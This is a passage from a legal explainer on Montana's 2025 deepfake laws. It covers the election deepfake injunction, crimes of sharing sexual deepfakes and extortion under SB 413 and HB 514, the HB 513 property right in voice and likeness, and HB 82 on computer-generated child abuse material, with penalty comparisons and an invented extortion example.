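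In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a case brought by a satirical website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the act, which banned recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote.

Monforton and Schulman called Montana's law more sweeping than California's or Hawaii's. They have a point about fault, since California required knowledge and malice, Hawaii required recklessness and Montana requires only negligence. Montana also adds criminal penalties that California's law lacked. Montana's law is milder than California's in other ways, such as exempting satire without requiring a label, but a court still issued an order against its enforcement.

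Minnesota, by contrast, can keep enforcing its deepfake ban during a lawsuit, under a February 2026 federal appeals court ruling. The court based its decision on delay rather than free speech, because a legislator who challenged the ban had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Montana also accused Bartel of delay, but his lawyers replied that he had no reason to hurry because Montana's law applies only around elections.

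### Who the order protects

The injunction covers only Bartel and his committee. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to block a policy for people who are not part of the case. Although her reasoning about SB 25 would apply to any sponsor, the law remains in force for every other campaign in Montana. Readers can easily miss this in headlines announcing that a court had blocked the law.

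Another committee that received a complaint could cite the ruling and ask for the same protection, with a good chance of getting it. But it would need a lawyer and enough time before the election, so a cautious campaign would probably add the label or drop the picture.

The injunction may not fully protect even Bartel. The defendants were public officials, but SB 25 also lets candidates sue. An injunction normally binds only the parties to a case, so a candidate who was not involved might still be able to sue Bartel over a new mailer, though the ruling would make that suit difficult to win.

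The order allowed Bartel and the committee to run the advertising they had planned for the November election, Lutey reports. It is provisional because Watters decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win. On 21 September, AI Challenge Watch listed the case as active and recorded no appeal. If the state loses, a severability clause in SB 25 would preserve any part of the law that can stand alone. The state could then try to save a narrower rule against fakes meant to deceive voters, but that rule would have to pass strict scrutiny.

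## Sexual deepfakes, extortion and the right to one's likeness

SB 25 protects only candidates and parties, but three other laws from the 2025 session protect people in general. SB 413 and HB 514 make it a crime to share certain sexual images, or to demand money by threatening to share them. HB 513 lets people sue over commercial use of a computer-generated copy of their voice or appearance.

### SB 413: sharing sexual deepfakes

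The Montana Legislature's *SB 413* (2025) created the crime of disclosing explicit synthetic media. The material must be an image or video, made or altered by technical means such as AI, that realistically shows an identifiable person doing something they did not do. It must also depict sexual conduct, intimate parts or sexual fluids. A crude cartoon or a fake sound recording would not qualify.

A person commits the crime by knowingly or purposely doing any of the following:

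- sharing the material when they know, or reasonably should know, that the person shown did not consent and that sharing it would cause that person substantial emotional distress;
- sharing it with intent to terrify, intimidate, threaten, harass or injure the person shown;
- possessing it and threatening to share it, with intent to get money or something else of value from the person shown.

The rule on consent and distress is the broadest, because prosecutors do not have to prove malice. A student who sends one friend a fake nude of a classmate as a joke could be guilty, since he should have known it would distress her. The rule on threats covers blackmailers who want real nude pictures instead of cash, because the law defines something of value to include sexually explicit images of the victim.

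SB 413 does not punish people who make deepfakes and keep them private, although Sagner described the bill as making it a crime to create them. It exempts disclosures made to report unlawful conduct, for legitimate research or education, or in ordinary legal proceedings. It has no exemption for art or satire, so a comedian who published a realistic sexual deepfake of a senator would have to rely on the First Amendment.

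Online services are not liable for what their users post unless they intentionally aid or abet the crime. Being slow to answer complaints probably doesn't meet that standard, but inviting users to post fake nudes of named people may.

According to Murphy's *Bill would make sharing explicit AI deepfakes a crime* (2025), the sponsor, Senator Laura Smith, wanted to give police more tools against extortion and intimidation. She deliberately limited the bill to sexual material and left other deepfakes for someone else's bill. At the first hearing, Nanette Gilbertson of the Montana County Attorneys' Association was the only person to speak for the bill, and one person spoke against it. Murphy does not report the opponent's reasons, and no legislator seems to have adopted them. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records final votes of 50 to 0 in the Senate and 99 to 0 in the House.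 Gianforte signed the bill on 12 May 2025, and it took effect immediately.

### HB 514: real and fabricated images

The Montana Legislature's *HB 514* (2025), sponsored by Representative Jill Cohenour, amended an existing offence called violating privacy in communications. Montana already punished people who published sexual images of someone without consent in order to harass or injure them. It also already punished attempts to extort money by electronic communication. HB 514 made four main changes:

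- The offence now covers "digitally fabricated" images, meaning media made by technical means, such as AI, that realistically show an identifiable person doing something they did not do.
- It now covers people who share sexual images without consent to get money, as well as those who do it to cause harm.
- Possessing real or fabricated sexual images and threatening to disclose them for money is now a crime in itself.
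- A second conviction for sharing the images, or for threatening to, is now a felony. Before, someone who shared them faced prison only from the third conviction.

Unlike SB 413, HB 514 covers real images, so it applies when someone leaks an ex-partner's private photographs. But prosecutors must prove that the person who shared the image wanted to cause harm or get something of value, so a student who shared a fake nude as a joke would probably not be guilty.

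The exemptions are also wider. *Privacy in communications* (2025), the amended section of the Montana Code Annotated, allows disclosures made in the public interest, in news reporting or in medical treatment, and disclosures of historic or artistic material. It also exempts images of people who voluntarily exposed themselves in public or commercial settings. These exemptions do not cover blackmail threats. They also do not apply to SB 413, so an artist with a good defence under HB 514 could still face an SB 413 charge over the same deepfake. HB 514 also gives online services fuller protection, with no exception for aiding or abetting.

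Neither HB 514 nor SB 413 gives victims a new right to sue. Sagner reported that HB 514 "creates a course of legal action", but the enacted text contains only crimes and criminal penalties. Recording Law's *Montana Deepfake Laws* (2026) also concludes that HB 514 creates no new right to sue. Victims may still have claims under general law, such as invasion of privacy, independent of either bill.

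Gianforte signed HB 514 on 13 May 2025, according to BillTrack50's *HB514* (2025). The bill does not specify an effective date, so it took effect on 1 October.

### How the penalties compare

Under both laws a court can impose a fine, imprisonment or both, up to these limits:

| | SB 413 | HB 514 |
|---|---|---|
| Images covered | Fabricated | Real or fabricated |
| First offence | $1,000 and one year in county jail | $500 and six months in county jail |
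| Repeat offence | $10,000 and five years in state prison | $25,000 and five years in prison |
| Person shown is under 18 | $10,000 and ten years in state prison | No separate penalty |

A first offender who posts a real nude photo therefore faces half the maximum jail term of one who posts a fake. This is hard to justify, since a victim can at least truthfully deny a fake. The legislature probably did not intend the difference, which seems to come from passing two overlapping bills without reconciling them.

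Each law also counts only its own convictions. Someone convicted under HB 514 for posting a real image would be a first offender if later charged under SB 413 over a fake one. Prosecutors could avoid this by using HB 514 both times, as long as they could prove the defendant's purpose.

### HB 513: a property right in voice and likeness

*HB 513* (2025), a civil law also from Cohenour, gives Montana residents a property right in their name, voice and visual likeness, whether or not they have ever made money from them. They can sell the right, license it or leave it to their heirs. It lasts for 20 years after death if the person's permanent home was in Montana when they died.

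The rule that enforces this right is much narrower than the right itself. It makes a person liable for publishing a computer-generated copy of someone's voice or appearance only if:

- the copy is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it is genuine;
- the publisher acted intentionally and for commercial use;
- the publisher actually knew that the copy was computer-generated and that the person shown, or whoever now holds the rights, had not authorised it.

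A shop would not break this rule by putting a customer's real photograph, or only her name, in an advertisement. Sagner reported that Cohenour said the bill would help protect Montanans from people who use AI to doctor voice recordings or photos. HB 513 does this only when the use is commercial, so someone who faked a recording to get a colleague fired would probably owe nothing under it, regardless of the harm.

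The makers and distributors of AI tools are liable only if they know a tool's primary purpose is to produce unauthorised copies of a "particular, identified individual" for commercial use. A company that sells a general voice-cloning program is not liable under this provision, even if it suspects some customers misuse the program. Someone who distributes a model built to imitate one singer, so that users can sell songs in her voice, could be liable.

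A successful claimant recovers actual damages plus the profits from the unauthorised use. To prove those profits, the claimant has to show only the revenue connected with that use, and the defendant must then prove any expenses to deduct. A publisher who reasonably believed the material was not an unauthorised copy does not owe actual damages, but the text appears to leave the publisher liable for profits. Claimants have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the violation.

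Some guides overstate what claimants can win. Recording Law lists at least $50,000 per violation, plus possible punitive damages and lawyers' fees. The enacted law does not include those terms, but an earlier print of the bill from the Montana Legislature does, which probably explains the mistake. Digital Policy Alert's *Act establishing property rights over name, voice, and visual likeness* (2025) describes the remedy correctly. The difference matters most to ordinary people. If a car dealer cloned the rancher's voice for a radio advertisement, the rancher's losses and the dealer's profits might both be too small to pay for a lawsuit.

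HB 513 has exceptions for news, sports broadcasts, commentary, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. It also allows film-makers to portray real people as themselves, unless the work creates a false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. All these exceptions apply only "to the extent the use is protected" by the First Amendment and the Montana constitution's free speech clause. A satirist would still have to show that her work is constitutionally protected, so the list adds little to the protection she already had. Broadband providers have a separate, unconditional exemption.

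### The governor's amendments

HB 513 had little opposition in the legislature. According to Montana Free Press, the House first passed it 97 to 1 and the Senate passed an amended version 50 to 0. Six House Republicans opposed the Senate's changes in a preliminary vote, but nobody voted against the bill the next day.

Gianforte returned the bill with amendments on 28 April, which Montana governors can do instead of signing or vetoing a bill. The next day, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, objected in a letter to Zolnikov and asked the legislature to keep the version it had passed (CCIA, 2025). CCIA complained that the governor had limited the free speech exceptions, removed commercial use from the definition of a digital visual depiction, and extended the right's duration after death from 10 years to 20.

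The complaint about commercial use is weak, because the enacted law still requires commercial use before anyone is liable. The complaint about free speech is stronger, because a broadcaster can easily check whether a programme is a news report but will find it much harder to predict whether a court would decide that the constitution protects it. The longer duration is a matter of judgement, since it gives heirs more control but advertisers and film-makers may need their permission for another decade.

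Legislators don't appear to have answered the letter publicly. On 30 April both chambers gave the governor's amendments final approval with no votes against, and Gianforte signed the bill on 13 May.

Gianforte's amendments to HB 513 are better evidence of his views than his signatures on the other bills. His office studied the bill closely enough to rewrite parts of it, and he chose stronger protection for individuals than the legislature had proposed. He proposed these changes less than two weeks after signing the Right to Compute Act, so he evidently did not see that act as a reason to regulate AI-generated copies of people less strictly.

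### An invented extortion case

Suppose a man in Billings uses AI to make a realistic nude image of a former colleague, an adult who also lives there. He texts her that he will post it online unless she pays him $2,000.

Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman and texts her a threat to post it unless she pays him. The threat is a crime under both SB 413 and HB 514, even if she never pays and he never posts anything, but making the image is not a crime under either. The text message probably also breaks the older rule against extortion by electronic communication. Prosecutors might prefer SB 413 for a first offence because its maximum jail term is longer. HB 513 does not apply because he has not published the image.

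Small changes to the facts would change which laws apply:

| What the man does | SB 413 | HB 514 | HB 513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens to post the fake unless she pays | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes the same threat with a real photograph | No | Yes | No |
| Demands the money from her husband instead | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Shows the fake to friends as a joke | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Sells copies of the fake online | Yes | Yes | Yes |

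Demanding the money from the husband makes a difference because SB 413 requires the money to be demanded from the person in the image. HB 514 refers to money from "an identifiable person", which could include someone else. But if the man sent the husband a copy of the fake to prove he had it, that would be a disclosure, and SB 413 would probably apply.

If he posted the image, the woman would probably care most about getting it taken down. None of the three Montana laws expressly provides for this, but the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Recording Law gives 19 May 2026 as the platforms' deadline for complying.

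No prosecution under SB 413 or HB 514 has come to light, and neither has a lawsuit under HB 513 or a constitutional challenge to any of the three. This is only weak evidence about how often people use the laws, because local newspapers may not report a first-offence misdemeanour and many victims of sexual blackmail do not want publicity.

### HB 82 and images of children

The Montana Legislature's *HB 82* (2025) extended the offence of sexual abuse of children to "computer-generated child pornography" from 1 July 2025. The term covers sexual images made by altering pictures of a real child, or by altering pictures of an adult to look like a child. It also covers sexual images of AI-generated people whom an ordinary viewer would take for real children. HB 82 added the term to the ban on possession but not to the separate ban on distribution. The gap may not matter much, since people who distribute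 an image normally possess it too.

The hardest constitutional question concerns images of wholly invented children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors, partly because making them harmed no real child. Montana's definition is narrower, covering only images virtually indistinguishable from those of a real child, but a defendant could still rely on that case.

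The Montana Department of Justice requested HB 82, and in its *Attorney General Knudsen, MTDOJ support legislation to protect children*, Knudsen said the bill would close gaps in the law. The department received 2,640 tips about child sexual abuse material in 2024, up from 798 in 2021, though these figures include material made without AI. Murphy's *Lawmakers hear testimony on role of AI in some child abuse cases* reports that Brian Cassidy, a state investigator, told legislators that some offenders used AI to alter a child's existing photo and others used it to make their messages sound more like a child's. Nobody spoke against the bill at that hearing.

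State prosecutors charged a Carter County man with three counts of possession on 21 August 2025, KGVO (2025) reported. It was the first prosecution under HB 82, according to westernmt.news' *Montana Man First Charged Under New AI Child Abuse Law*. Investigators alleged that he copied photos of a child from a parent's public social media account and used AI to turn them into abuse material. No report of a verdict or dismissal was found.

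His maximum sentence is unclear. The site reported a maximum of 100 years per count, but the statute sets a separate ten-year maximum for possession. The statute also requires a 100-year sentence when an adult's victim is 12 or younger, and it does not make clear whether this overrides the ten-year maximum.
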